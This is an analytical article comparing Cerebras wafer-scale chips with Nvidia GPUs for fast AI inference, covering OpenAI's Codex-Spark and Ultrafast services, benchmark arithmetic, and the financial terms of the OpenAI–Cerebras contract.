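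NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* explains that the company's engineers used software alone to make the server four times faster than their best earlier Blackwell result. Cerebras would have been almost ten times faster than the server at its earlier speed of about 260 tokens per second.

Much of the gain came from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. The large model keeps the tokens before the first wrong one and replaces that one with its own, so the quality of the text doesn't suffer.

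The speed-up depends on how often the guesses are right. Suppose the draft model guesses three tokens at a time, which worked best in Nvidia's tests, and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were. Every pass yields at least one token, because the large model always supplies one. The average is:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 2.95 tokens per pass

Drafting also takes time, but Nvidia reduced this overhead to 18%, which would leave a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Predictable text such as routine code speeds up more than unusual prose, so the result depends on which prompts are used in the benchmark.

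Cerebras also uses speculative decoding, but the technique should help GPUs more because they have more idle arithmetic circuits for checking the extra tokens. Mixture-of-experts models lose part of this benefit, since the extra tokens may need other experts. A comparison in which only one side uses speculative decoding is a poor measure of the chips' relative speed.

GPU operators can also use the gain to serve more customers instead of speeding up each response. With a draft model for gpt-oss-120b, NVIDIA tripled the total output of its GPUs while each user still got 100 tokens per second, so an operator could serve three times as many customers at that speed.

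### Other causes of variation

Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the data the chip has to read. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports speeds for GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters. With standard software, the fastest GPU system reached 136 tokens per second at 8 bits and 256 at 4 bits. Lower precision can make answers worse, so Artificial Analysis also checks how much of a model's accuracy each service preserves. In November, Cerebras's version of gpt-oss-120b scored 92% of the reference score and Azure's scored 97%. Artificial Analysis attributes such losses to reduced precision or other settings, but doesn't say which applies to Cerebras.

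Longer prompts also slow GPUs because they enlarge the KV cache. In one test by Shan and colleagues, lengthening the prompt from about 1,000 tokens to 8,000 cut the speed of an eight-GPU server from 494 to 340 tokens per second. The wafer has spare bandwidth for reading the cache, so longer prompts probably increase its speed advantage, up to the maximum length that Cerebras accepts.

The main improvement in newer GPUs is that they lose less total output when they serve each user faster. According to Xie and colleagues, Nvidia's GB300 rack produces 20 times as much total output per GPU as the H100 at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times as much at 120. A provider that still uses H100s therefore has a strong reason to keep its service slow, and a speedup measured against that service partly reflects the age of its hardware.

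The design of the model matters at least as much. Shan and colleagues say that no server with eight GPUs can match Cerebras on a conventional 70-billion-parameter model, however good its software. But GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model, requires reading only about 21 GB from memory per token at 4 bits. Eight B200s have enough bandwidth to do that about 3,000 times a second, so something other than bandwidth makes GPUs slower on models like this, and better software can reduce the difference.

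### How 2,625 becomes 15

Cerebras advertises 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 but 15 times the speed of GPU services. The Llama figures from the prospectus show why the speed advantage is so much smaller than the bandwidth advantage. The table assumes 16-bit weights and a GPU service that uses eight B200s. The fastest cloud company in the prospectus may use a different setup, so the steps are only illustrative.

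| What is compared | GPU side | Cerebras side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth of one B200 and one wafer | 8 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 2,625 |
| Bandwidth of eight B200s and one wafer | 64 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 328 |
| Time per token: GPUs at their bandwidth limit, Cerebras as reported | 2.2 ms | 0.41 ms | 5.4 |
| Time per token: both as reported | 6.1 ms | 0.41 ms | 15 |

Eight GPUs read in parallel, which reduces the ratio to 328. Cerebras doesn't gain in the same way from using four wafers for this model, because each token passes through them one after another.

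The largest drop comes next. Davies and colleagues calculate the time per token as:

time per token = the longer of (reading, arithmetic) + delays

More bandwidth shortens only the time spent reading data, and much of Cerebras's 0.41 milliseconds is spent on other work, such as sending messages between cores. The CS-4 can nearly double the output speed because its higher clock also speeds up the arithmetic and the messages.

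The ratio rises again in the last row because the GPU service is also far from its limit. It takes 6.1 milliseconds per token, although reading the weights requires only 2.2. The reported lead of 15 is therefore the product of two factors. The first, about 5.4, is an advantage that eight B200s could not overcome with better software unless they used speculative decoding or fewer bits per weight. The second, 2.8, comes from how the cloud company runs its GPUs, including its batch size.

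In principle, a GPU system could get much closer to the wafer's speed. Davies and colleagues model a wafer-sized chip that serves a single user of a 70-billion-parameter LLM only 1.6 times as fast as 128 ordinary chips with HBM. They assume far shorter delays between those chips than existing GPU systems achieve, so the 1.6 figure is a lower bound on the wafer's advantage, not a forecast.

### The claim of 30 times

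The higher claim for the CS-4, 30 times faster, also rests on gpt-oss-120b. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* reports that Cerebras based it on more than 4,400 tokens per second per user. Dividing that by 30 gives a GPU speed of about 147 tokens per second, which is slower than the median GPU service that month. The CS-4 would have been 13 times faster than Databricks, the fastest GPU service. Cerebras cites Artificial Analysis and internal benchmarking as its sources, and its product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, uses only the general term "GPUs" for the comparison.

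Xie and colleagues think 30 times faster is fair. They expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on the largest models and the CS-3 about 2,000. For Blackwell GPUs they assume 100 with a reasonable number of users, or 200 in theory, so the CS-4 would be 20 to 40 times faster. That range is probably right for the services that most people use. But nine days earlier SemiAnalysis, the firm they write for, had published a figure of 494 tokens per second for eight Blackwell GPUs running GLM-5. Compared with that, the CS-4 would be about eight times faster, although GLM-5 may be smaller than the models Xie and colleagues have in mind.

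No measurements yet support Cerebras's claims about still larger models. At the launch, Cerebras said the CS-4 could exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models above 10 trillion parameters, and labeled this an extrapolation. The model size given on the product page is now 50 trillion parameters.

### How GPU services have changed

For gpt-oss-120b, the best GPU results given above rose from about 203 tokens per second at the model's launch in 2025 to more than 600 in April 2026, but the fastest GPU service in August reached only 328. Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras at 2,700 tokens per second at launch, 1,652 in April and 1,851 in August. Artificial Analysis's standard test now uses prompts of 10,000 tokens, which may explain part of the drop in Cerebras's speed since launch.

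The more important change is in software. A GPU normally generates a token by running a long series of small programs, called kernels. Each kernel takes time to start and finish, and writes its results to HBM for the next one to read. These delays hardly matter when a large batch keeps every kernel busy, but they take up most of the time when serving a single user. TileRT, the software behind the 494 tokens per second, combines the whole decode step into one program that stays on the GPU and overlaps reading, calculating and communicating. At 8 bits per weight, GLM-5 ran 3.6 times faster with TileRT than the best result with standard software.

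It has serious drawbacks. The version that Shan and colleagues tested serves one request at a time on each eight-GPU server, which is about as expensive as inference gets, and its developers have to adapt it to each new model by hand. Even so, the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast versions of their models that run on it. When demand for speed falls, they can return the same GPUs to ordinary work, which a company with dedicated wafers can't do.

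## February to December 2026: the OpenAI models that run on Cerebras

OpenAI released its first model on Cerebras wafers, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on 12 February 2026, four weeks after announcing the deal. The model writes code in Codex, and its users had to accept weaker answers in return for speed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips* described it as OpenAI's first production deployment outside its long-standing Nvidia systems. In August, OpenAI began offering selected companies a much more capable model on the wafers, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not require that trade-off.

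### A smaller model for live coding

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes Codex-Spark as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use it as a research preview in the Codex app, on the command line and in the code editor VS Code. A few companies also got it through the API, the interface for building OpenAI's models into other software. OpenAI set separate usage limits for the model and warned of queues at busy times, because Cerebras was still adding capacity.

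OpenAI intended the model for small changes that a programmer can watch and interrupt. By default, it edits as little as possible and runs tests only if the user asks. Skipping tests also makes it feel faster, because a faster AI chip doesn't shorten the time they take, but it leaves more checking to the programmer.

Codex-Spark reads only text, and at most 128,000 tokens at a time. Long coding sessions exceed that limit, as did almost half of the coding-tool requests that Xie and colleagues collected.

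The smaller model, Codex-Spark, is also less able. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of software work by agents, it completed 58.4% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for the full GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. An older small model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, scored 46.1%. The gap between Codex-Spark and the full model was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, where Codex-Spark came close to the full model's accuracy and took two to three minutes per task instead of 15 to 17.

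A programmer could run Codex-Spark five times in the time the full model needs for one attempt. The extra attempts help when a failure is easy to see, such as a button in the wrong place, but much less with a subtle bug, which may take longer to notice than it took the model to write. They also don't help if the problem is beyond the model's ability.

Willison (2026), who had early access to Codex-Spark, describes a test in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* that asked it and the full GPT‑5.3‑Codex to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Codex-Spark finished much sooner, but it drew an orange duck fused with its bicycle, while the full model drew a far better pelican. Willison still expected Codex-Spark to be extremely useful for hands-on coding, because quick replies let a programmer stay focused.

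### Two models and two chips

*OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Codex-Spark is roughly 15 times as fast as its predecessor, presumably the full GPT-5.3-Codex. That would put the full model at about 67 tokens per second.

The ratio combines the effects of a faster chip and a smaller model. A smaller model has fewer weights to read for each token, so it would run faster on GPUs too. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give either model's size, but suppose Codex-Spark reads a third as many bytes per token as the full model. If reading limits the GPUs' speed, they would run Codex-Spark about three times as fast as the full model, and the wafer would account for only the remaining factor of five. The announcement also doesn't give Codex-Spark's speed on GPUs or the full model's speed on wafers, and either number would separate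 the two effects.

Anthropic had just taken the opposite approach with Claude Opus 4.6, selling a new fast mode that kept the large model. Edwards reports that this mode ran at about 2.5 times the standard 68.2 tokens per second. That is about 170 tokens per second, a sixth of Codex-Spark's speed.

Cerebras runs gpt-oss-120b at nearly twice the 1,000 tokens per second that OpenAI gave for Codex-Spark. Codex-Spark may be the larger model, or OpenAI may have announced a speed it could guarantee under load.

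### The delays outside the chip

OpenAI estimated how long a coding task takes by adding four parts:

duration = output tokens ÷ output speed + prompt tokens ÷ prefill speed + tool time + network overhead

The two to three minutes on SWE-Bench Pro are therefore calculated rather than measured. More important, fast decode, the wafer's main strength, shortens only the first part. OpenAI wrote that it noticed this while training Codex-Spark, and that it then had to remove delays along the whole path from user to model.

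Until then, each step of an agent's work had a lot of communication overhead between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers. OpenAI introduced a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between steps. It also rewrote parts of its inference software and changed how a session starts. Together, the changes cut the overhead per round trip by 80%, the overhead per token by 30% and the time to first token by 50%.

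Suppose a programmer asks for a small edit that takes three requests and 600 output tokens. Prefill and tools each take one second in total, and each round trip adds half a second of overhead. The table shows the wait in seconds, with only the 80% cut applied in the last column.

| Part of the wait | Full model at 67 tokens/s | Codex-Spark, old overhead | Codex-Spark, new overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
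| Writing 600 tokens | 9.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prefill | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tools | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Network overhead | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

Network overhead accounts for 12% of the wait with the full model and 37% with Codex-Spark. OpenAI could ignore it while the model was slow. Overhead per token also matters more as the model gets faster. At 67 tokens per second, the model produces a token every 15 milliseconds, so an extra half a millisecond of handling hardly matters. At 1,000 tokens per second, it would take up half of the one millisecond available for each token.

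Faster connections also help models on GPUs. OpenAI switched them on by default for Codex-Spark and planned to do the same for its other models soon after. In the example, the full model's wait would fall from 12.5 seconds to 11.3. Some of the advantage that users noticed in February may therefore have come from software unrelated to Cerebras.

### GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second

OpenAI said in February that it would later run its larger frontier models on the wafers. It announced the first on 26 June, in one line of its post about the GPT-5.6 family, as the newsletter article *The Sol Also Rises* notes. The article calls the plan unexpected, partly because GPT-5.6 is presumably built on the same pretraining as GPT-5.5. If so, OpenAI probably didn't design the model with the wafer's small memory in mind, and Cerebras had to fit an existing design onto its machines.

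On 13 August, OpenAI began previewing Ultrafast, a new service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as Standard processing (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Only a select group of API customers could use it. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, a sign-up page for other companies, says that capacity is limited and that OpenAI chooses customers by availability and how well their work suits the service. Neither page gives a price.

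Unlike Codex-Spark, this is the same model that OpenAI offers at normal speed. Cerebras (2026) wrote that the weights, numerical precision, context settings and reasoning settings match those of the standard service. According to Cerebras, only the hardware differs, with the model's layers spread over several CS-3s. Matching context settings would mean that Cerebras no longer had to limit OpenAI's customers to 128,000 tokens, as with Codex-Spark.

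The claim of equal quality comes from Cerebras, which sells the hardware. It is plausible, since OpenAI has little reason to offer a weaker version of its model under the same name. But Cerebras's version of gpt-oss-120b scored somewhat below the reference in tests by Artificial Analysis, so independent testing would be useful here too.

The 14-fold ratio is better evidence about the chip than Codex-Spark's 15-fold ratio, because both speeds are for the same model. But it still compares two services that OpenAI runs for different purposes. *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, puts Standard's speed at about 53 tokens per second. In a July post about efficiency, OpenAI described how it had tuned its ordinary service for GPT-5.6 to get more output from the same hardware. Such tuning usually slows replies to each user.

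OpenAI also sells a Fast mode, which has run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed since 30 July, at twice the price, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Fast mode*. The table compares 750 tokens per second with the speeds of Fast mode and other services. The Fast mode figure is 2.5 times the Standard speed of 53 tokens per second, and the Fable 5 figure is calculated from Cerebras's statement that Ultrafast is 11 times faster than Fable 5.

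| Service | Output speed | Ultrafast's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 53 tokens/s | 14× |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 tokens/s | 11× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to about 133 tokens/s | 6× |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 tokens/s | 5× |

Ultrafast is about six times as fast as Fast mode, which is the fairer comparison for customers who would otherwise pay for Fast mode. *The Sol Also Rises* had put the figure at around seven times, before OpenAI sped up Fast mode.

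### Why 14 times faster output finishes a task 5.6 times sooner

*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes how Cerebras measured the time Ultrafast saves on complete tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal, financial and engineering documents. On 31 July, Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on both services, in Codex at the medium reasoning setting. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster, with no loss of quality.

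The difference between 14 and 5.6 shows how much of the original time the model spent generating tokens. Let g be that share. If Ultrafast speeds up generation by the full 14 times and leaves everything else unchanged, then:

(1 − g) + g ÷ 14 = 1 ÷ 5.6

This gives g ≈ 0.88. Out of 100 minutes on Standard, the model spent about 88 generating tokens, and about 12 went to other things, such as running tools, reading prompts and waiting for the network. Ultrafast cuts the 88 minutes to about 6 but doesn't shorten the other 12, which now make up nearly two thirds of the total. Amdahl's law describes this effect.

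The next table applies the same split to other speeds.

| Speed of generation | Generating | Everything else | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5 min | 11.5 min | 100 min | 1× |
| 2.5 times faster (Fast mode) | 35.4 min | 11.5 min | 46.9 min | 2.1× |
| 14 times faster (Ultrafast) | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 17.9 min | 5.6× |
| 28 times faster | 3.2 min | 11.5 min | 14.7 min | 6.8× |
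| Instant | 0 min | 11.5 min | 11.5 min | 8.7× |

Doubling the speed again, roughly what Cerebras promises with the CS-4, would save only three more minutes. OpenAI could gain more by shortening the other 11.5 minutes. If it halved them and kept the present chip, the task would take about 12 minutes, almost as short as with an infinitely fast chip. The work on connections in February was therefore a sensible use of engineers' time.

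The 88% share is a minimum if the assumptions hold, because 750 tokens per second is the top speed, not the average. If the model ran only 10 times faster on average, generation would have taken 91% of the original time. The calculation also assumes that the model wrote the same number of tokens on both services. Cerebras later described the tasks as a "quality-matched sample," which suggests that it chose them partly by the quality of the answers, but it didn't explain how it made the selection.

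The split will differ for other work. A model at a higher reasoning setting writes more tokens between tool calls, so its speedup from Ultrafast should be closer to the full 14 times. An agent that has to compile a large program after every change would gain much less.

### Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours

Cerebras also compared GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that mostly require expert knowledge. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered them all in 11 hours and 11 minutes on 10 July. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes between 13 and 15 July and reached comparable accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol used Codex and Claude Fable 5 used Claude Code, both at the "xhigh" reasoning setting.

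That makes Ultrafast seven times faster, at about 16 seconds per question compared with 113. But the test compares two companies' models, agent programs and services as well as their chips. A setting called "xhigh" may not produce the same amount of thinking in both models. Ultrafast's output speed was 11 times higher, and the published figures fit two explanations for why it finished only seven times faster. If both models spent nearly all their time generating, GPT-5.6 Sol must have written over 50% more tokens. If they wrote equally many, about 6% of Claude's time went to something other than generation.

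The total time also matters less than it appears to, because the exam questions don't depend on each other. Anyone who wanted the results quickly could send hundreds of questions at once and finish within hours on slow chips. The wafer's advantage is in work that can't be divided this way, such as a single hard question or a chain of steps.

In its 27 August post, Cerebras gave a similar figure of 6.9 times for "matched questions" from the exam. It didn't say clearly whether the baseline was GPT-5.6 Sol on Standard or Claude Fable 5. If it was Standard, generation took up about 92% of the original time, which would make sense because exam questions involve a lot of thinking and little tool use.

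### What early users did with it

Most public comments on Ultrafast come from people that OpenAI or Cerebras chose to quote. John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants at the trading firm Jane Street, told OpenAI that the speed increase was impressive and let developers work alongside the models in a more focused way. Er quotes Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher, who used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now found that it finished before he could switch to something else. The 5.6-fold gain on GDPval would cut a two-minute wait to about 21 seconds, which is hardly long enough to start other work.

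Wang's comment suggests that faster agents help programmers concentrate, a benefit the benchmarks don't measure. Programmers with slow agents often start several at once and switch between them, which keeps the machines busy but makes it hard to focus on any one problem. Er suggests using Ultrafast for the few problems that deserve full attention and Standard for routine tasks that can run in parallel. For a company, this would also limit how much of its work needs the scarce fast service.

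OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast when one of their systems fails. The model reads logs, summarizes what colleagues have already found and suggests what to check next, while the engineers decide on the fix and deploy it. This is one of the strongest uses for fast output because the steps depend on each other, several people are waiting, and every minute of an outage costs money.

The research example is less convincing. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and OpenAI expects Ultrafast to allow several such rounds in a working day. Faster tokens shorten the planning, coding and analysis, but not an experiment that trains a small model on GPUs for eight hours.

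OpenAI's other suggestions include customer support, voice, fraud detection and helping shoppers who are about to abandon a purchase. In all of these, someone outside the company is waiting and may leave. In August, OpenAI was still working with its first customers to learn where the speed helps most, and planned to use the findings to guide how it expands the service.

### Ultrafast without Cerebras

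On 1 October, OpenAI made Ultrafast available for a newer and more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, but this version runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. In an article on Nvidia's blog, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) reports that this version generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as Astra's Standard mode. Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, said in the article that OpenAI had used its internal models to optimize the software for the GPUs.

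The two ratios don't establish which service is faster, because they have different baselines. GPT-5.6 Sol is up to 14 times faster than its own Standard service, while GPT-6 Astra is up to 8 times faster than a different one. Harris gives no speed in tokens per second. Still, OpenAI evidently thought GPUs were fast enough for a service with the name it had introduced for Cerebras seven weeks earlier.

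OpenAI also offered the GPU version more widely. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that all API users of GPT-6 Astra have access to Ultrafast. Subscribers on eligible plans can also use it in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for professional tasks.

By late November, OpenAI offered Ultrafast for a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra and nearly as capable. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, updated around the start of December, lists Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and doesn't mention GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't name the hardware for either model. GPT-6.1 Sol might run on Cerebras, as its predecessor did, or on GPUs, as Astra does. Customers can have their data processed in the EU with GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast but not with Astra Ultrafast. The same restriction applies to Fast mode, so it is little evidence of which chips Ultrafast uses.

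| Service | Start | Hardware | Announced speed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 12 February | Cerebras WSE-3 | over 1,000 tokens/s | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in Codex, a few API partners |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 13 August | Cerebras WSE-3 | up to 750 tokens/s, 14× Standard | selected API customers |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | by 1 October | Nvidia Blackwell | up to 8× Standard | API customers, eligible plans in Codex and ChatGPT Work |
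| GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | by late November | not named | not given in the FAQ | API customers with access, eligible plans in Codex and ChatGPT Work |

OpenAI may have invited more companies to the GPT-5.6 Sol preview without announcing it, or moved them to a newer model. It had also planned more models like Codex-Spark, with larger sizes, longer contexts and image input. *Speed*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation from the time of GPT-5.4, still described Codex-Spark as a less capable model, separate from the main model's fast mode.

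### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's Cerebras announcements mention Codex and the API. Greg Brockman had said in January that the deal would help speed up ChatGPT, but neither the February release nor the August one covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use Codex-Spark in Codex, but not in the chat window.

OpenAI could send some ChatGPT conversations to Cerebras wafers without telling anyone. It built Cerebras into the same serving system as its other machines, so the chat application wouldn't need to change. Large-scale use still seems unlikely, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and in August OpenAI was short of capacity and picking API customers one at a time.

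Cost is another reason to keep most conversations on GPUs. When it released Codex-Spark, OpenAI wrote that GPUs "deliver the most cost effective tokens for broad usage" and that Cerebras was for work that needs extremely low latency. For short chat answers, OpenAI would pay more for a difference that few users would notice. Voice replies would benefit more. OpenAI listed voice among the intended uses for API customers, but it hasn't announced that ChatGPT Voice runs on Cerebras.

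## What the contract costs and what OpenAI receives

OpenAI has agreed to pay more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing, or about $27 million per megawatt. In return, OpenAI gets to use the machines for several years, while Cerebras houses and runs them. OpenAI also has the right to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares for a total of $334. Those shares would be about 11% of the company if every outstanding option, warrant and stock award became a share. Cerebras disclosed these terms in its May 2026 prospectus.

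### Terms of the agreement

The companies signed in December 2025, a few weeks before the announcement. OpenAI must buy the 750 megawatts and Cerebras must deliver them.

| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Committed capacity | 750 MW, in stages from 2026 through 2028 |
| Option for OpenAI | 1.25 GW more by the end of 2030 |
| Length of use | three or four years per stage, which OpenAI can extend to five |
| Value | more than $20 billion |
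| Loan from OpenAI | $1 billion at 6% interest |
| Warrant for OpenAI | up to 33.4 million shares at $0.00001 each |

Claw Times, relaying CNBC's reading of the filing, puts the schedule at 250 megawatts a year.

Bloomberg's January figure of more than $10 billion is consistent with the $20 billion in the prospectus, since both are minimums. Particle.news' *Cerebras Files for IPO as Reports Tie OpenAI to Multibillion-Dollar Deal* summarizes a report by The Information that OpenAI could spend up to $30 billion and receive up to 10% of Cerebras in return. This is harder to reconcile with the prospectus, which requires OpenAI to buy 2 gigawatts to receive the full warrant. At the price of the first 750 megawatts, that would cost over $53 billion. Either the later capacity is much cheaper or the report described different terms.

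Cerebras rents space and power in data centers on long leases, installs its systems there and sells OpenAI the capacity. It calls such contracts take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the machines whether or not it uses them. OpenAI starts paying for each stage when Cerebras delivers it and also reimburses some of the data-center costs, so its total bill may be higher than the fees for capacity.

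This spares OpenAI from building chilled-water data centers for an unusual machine and leaves the construction risk with Cerebras. OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses its deadlines or the service fails too often.

The agreement also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some named competitors of OpenAI. A fast chip is worth more to OpenAI if its rivals can't rent the same one. Cerebras warns investors that it may lose business with leading AI companies because of such clauses. It has since made a deal with Amazon, and *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports another with Microsoft, so the clause evidently allows some deals with the big cloud companies.

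The two companies also agreed to design future models and Cerebras hardware together. This could matter a lot in the long run, because a model designed for the wafer could have layers sized to fill the wafer's memory and a more compact KV cache. But as OpenAI adapts its models more closely to the wafer, they become harder to move to other hardware.

### The loan

OpenAI lent Cerebras the $1 billion in January 2026 to speed up its engineering, manufacturing and data-center work. Cerebras had $702 million in cash at the end of 2025, so the loan more than doubled what it could spend. (The stock-market listing in May brought in another $5.4 billion, which made the loan much less important.)

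Cerebras repays the loan in equal installments over three years, starting once it has delivered the first 250 megawatts. Interest on the full amount comes to $60 million a year, but OpenAI waives the interest on any part Cerebras repays in computing capacity or hardware instead of cash. The loan therefore works much like an advance payment.

OpenAI has strong protection if the agreement ends for any reason other than its own serious breach. It can take control of the loan money still in the account, and Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance at once. A long delay could therefore leave Cerebras without its largest contract and with a debt of up to $1 billion due immediately.

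### The warrant

A warrant is a right to buy shares from a company at a fixed price. OpenAI's price is so low that the shares are practically free, but it can buy them only as it meets certain conditions.

| Shares | When OpenAI can buy them |
|---|---|
| 4.5 million | since January 2026, when Cerebras received the loan |
| 5.6 million | once Cerebras is worth more than $40 billion on a 30-day average, or OpenAI has paid a certain amount in fees |
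| 23.4 million | in stages, on agreed delivery dates for capacity up to 2 GW |

The $40 billion threshold is roughly $180 per share, about what Cerebras sold its stock for in May. OpenAI will probably get those 5.6 million shares even if the stock stays below that price, because it only has to keep paying its fees to receive them. The shares carry no votes, so they give OpenAI no control over Cerebras. OpenAI can require Cerebras to register them for public sale.

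Amazon got much worse terms than OpenAI. In March, Cerebras promised Amazon a warrant for 2.7 million shares at $100 each. At the closing price of $105.36 on 4 December, Amazon would gain about $5 per share and OpenAI about $105. OpenAI had committed to far more capacity, and it signed when Cerebras still depended on two customers in Abu Dhabi for most of its revenue.

### A discount on computing

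The warrant can be seen as a rebate. If OpenAI gets the 10 million shares in the first two rows and the other 23.4 million are spread evenly over 2 gigawatts, it would receive about 18.8 million shares for the 750 megawatts alone. The value of those shares depends heavily on the date.

| Share price | Value of 18.8 million shares | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $36.23, staff share buyback, December 2025 | $0.7 billion | 3% |
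| $89.02, private funding round, early 2026 | $1.7 billion | 8% |
| $185.00, stock-market listing, May 2026 | $3.5 billion | 17% |
| $105.36, close on 4 December 2026 | $2.0 billion | 10% |

When OpenAI signed, the rebate was worth about 3%. Within two months investors were paying two and a half times as much for the shares. The OpenAI contract was surely one of the main reasons for the increase, which also raised the value of OpenAI's rebate.

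Cerebras also treats the warrants as a discount in its accounts. As it delivers to customers who hold warrants, it subtracts part of the warrants' value from its revenue, although the customers still pay their invoices in full. It subtracted $36.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

### A circular arrangement

The deal can also be read less favorably, because OpenAI is Cerebras's customer, lender and future shareholder at the same time. OpenAI's money helps Cerebras build the machines, OpenAI's fees become Cerebras's revenue, and that revenue supports a share price from which OpenAI profits. An outside investor can't easily tell how much OpenAI would have ordered without the shares. Cerebras also gave G42, another customer, warrants to buy 3.5 million shares at a cent each.

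This criticism seems only partly right. In the most worrying kind of circular deal, a supplier funds its customer's purchases, so the sales are weak evidence of demand. Here the cash goes from OpenAI to Cerebras. The loan is also only about 5% of the contract's value, and even at the listing price the shares would cover less than a fifth of the fees, so OpenAI has to find most of the $20 billion elsewhere.

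A bigger problem is that the warrant is a poor hedge for OpenAI, because the discount shrinks just when the company needs to save money. On 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. Cerebras's shares fell by almost 18% the next day (Prior, 2026, *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*), which cut the value of the full warrant by about $750 million.

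### How many wafers 750 megawatts would power

A CS-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts would run about 30,000 of them. If the 750 megawatts includes power for cooling and other equipment, and that takes a fifth of the total, the number falls to 24,000. A CS-4 rack holds three wafers and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so the full 750 megawatts would run about 5,800 racks. OpenAI will probably get a mixture of CS-3s and CS-4s.

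| 750 MW of | Wafers | Total SRAM | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-3 | 30,000 | 1.3 PB | 630,000 PB/s |
| CS-4 | 17,300 | 0.8 PB | 744,000 PB/s |

The contract is measured in megawatts, so Cerebras can meet it with 42% fewer wafers by switching to the CS-4. OpenAI would get 18% more bandwidth but 42% less memory, which limits how many users it can serve at once. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which needs 59 wafers, 30,000 CS-3s could hold about 500 copies. Each copy would have room for about 180 requests of 256,000 tokens, so OpenAI could serve about 90,000 at a time, enough for many programmers but only a small fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

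Cerebras has never built anything close to this many machines. In May it said it had deployed more than 100 exaflops of computing. At the advertised 125 petaflops per CS-3, that equals about 800 systems, or 20 megawatts. The first 250 megawatts would need 10,000 CS-3s, or about 27 a day for a year.

Cerebras (2026) said in August that its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold during the year. A tenfold increase is probably not enough. Kundu and colleagues estimate that each system costs $2 million to $3 million, so Cerebras's 2025 hardware revenue of $358 million would correspond to between 120 and 180 systems. Cerebras also built systems for its own cloud, but even if it made 500 in all, ten times that would be 5,000, half of the 10,000 or so CS-3s that would make up 250 megawatts.

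At TSMC's price of around $20,000 each, 30,000 wafers cost $600 million, or 3% of the contract. The other parts may be harder to get, because Cerebras buys some components from a single supplier and mostly has no long-term commitments from its manufacturers.

The contract price also makes the usual estimates for a CS-3 look too high. Dividing $20 billion by 30,000 systems gives about $670,000 each, including three or four years of operation. Kundu and colleagues estimate at least three times that for the hardware alone. OpenAI presumably got a large volume discount, and the laboratories that paid millions for one or two early machines were also covering years of development.

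### Deliveries so far

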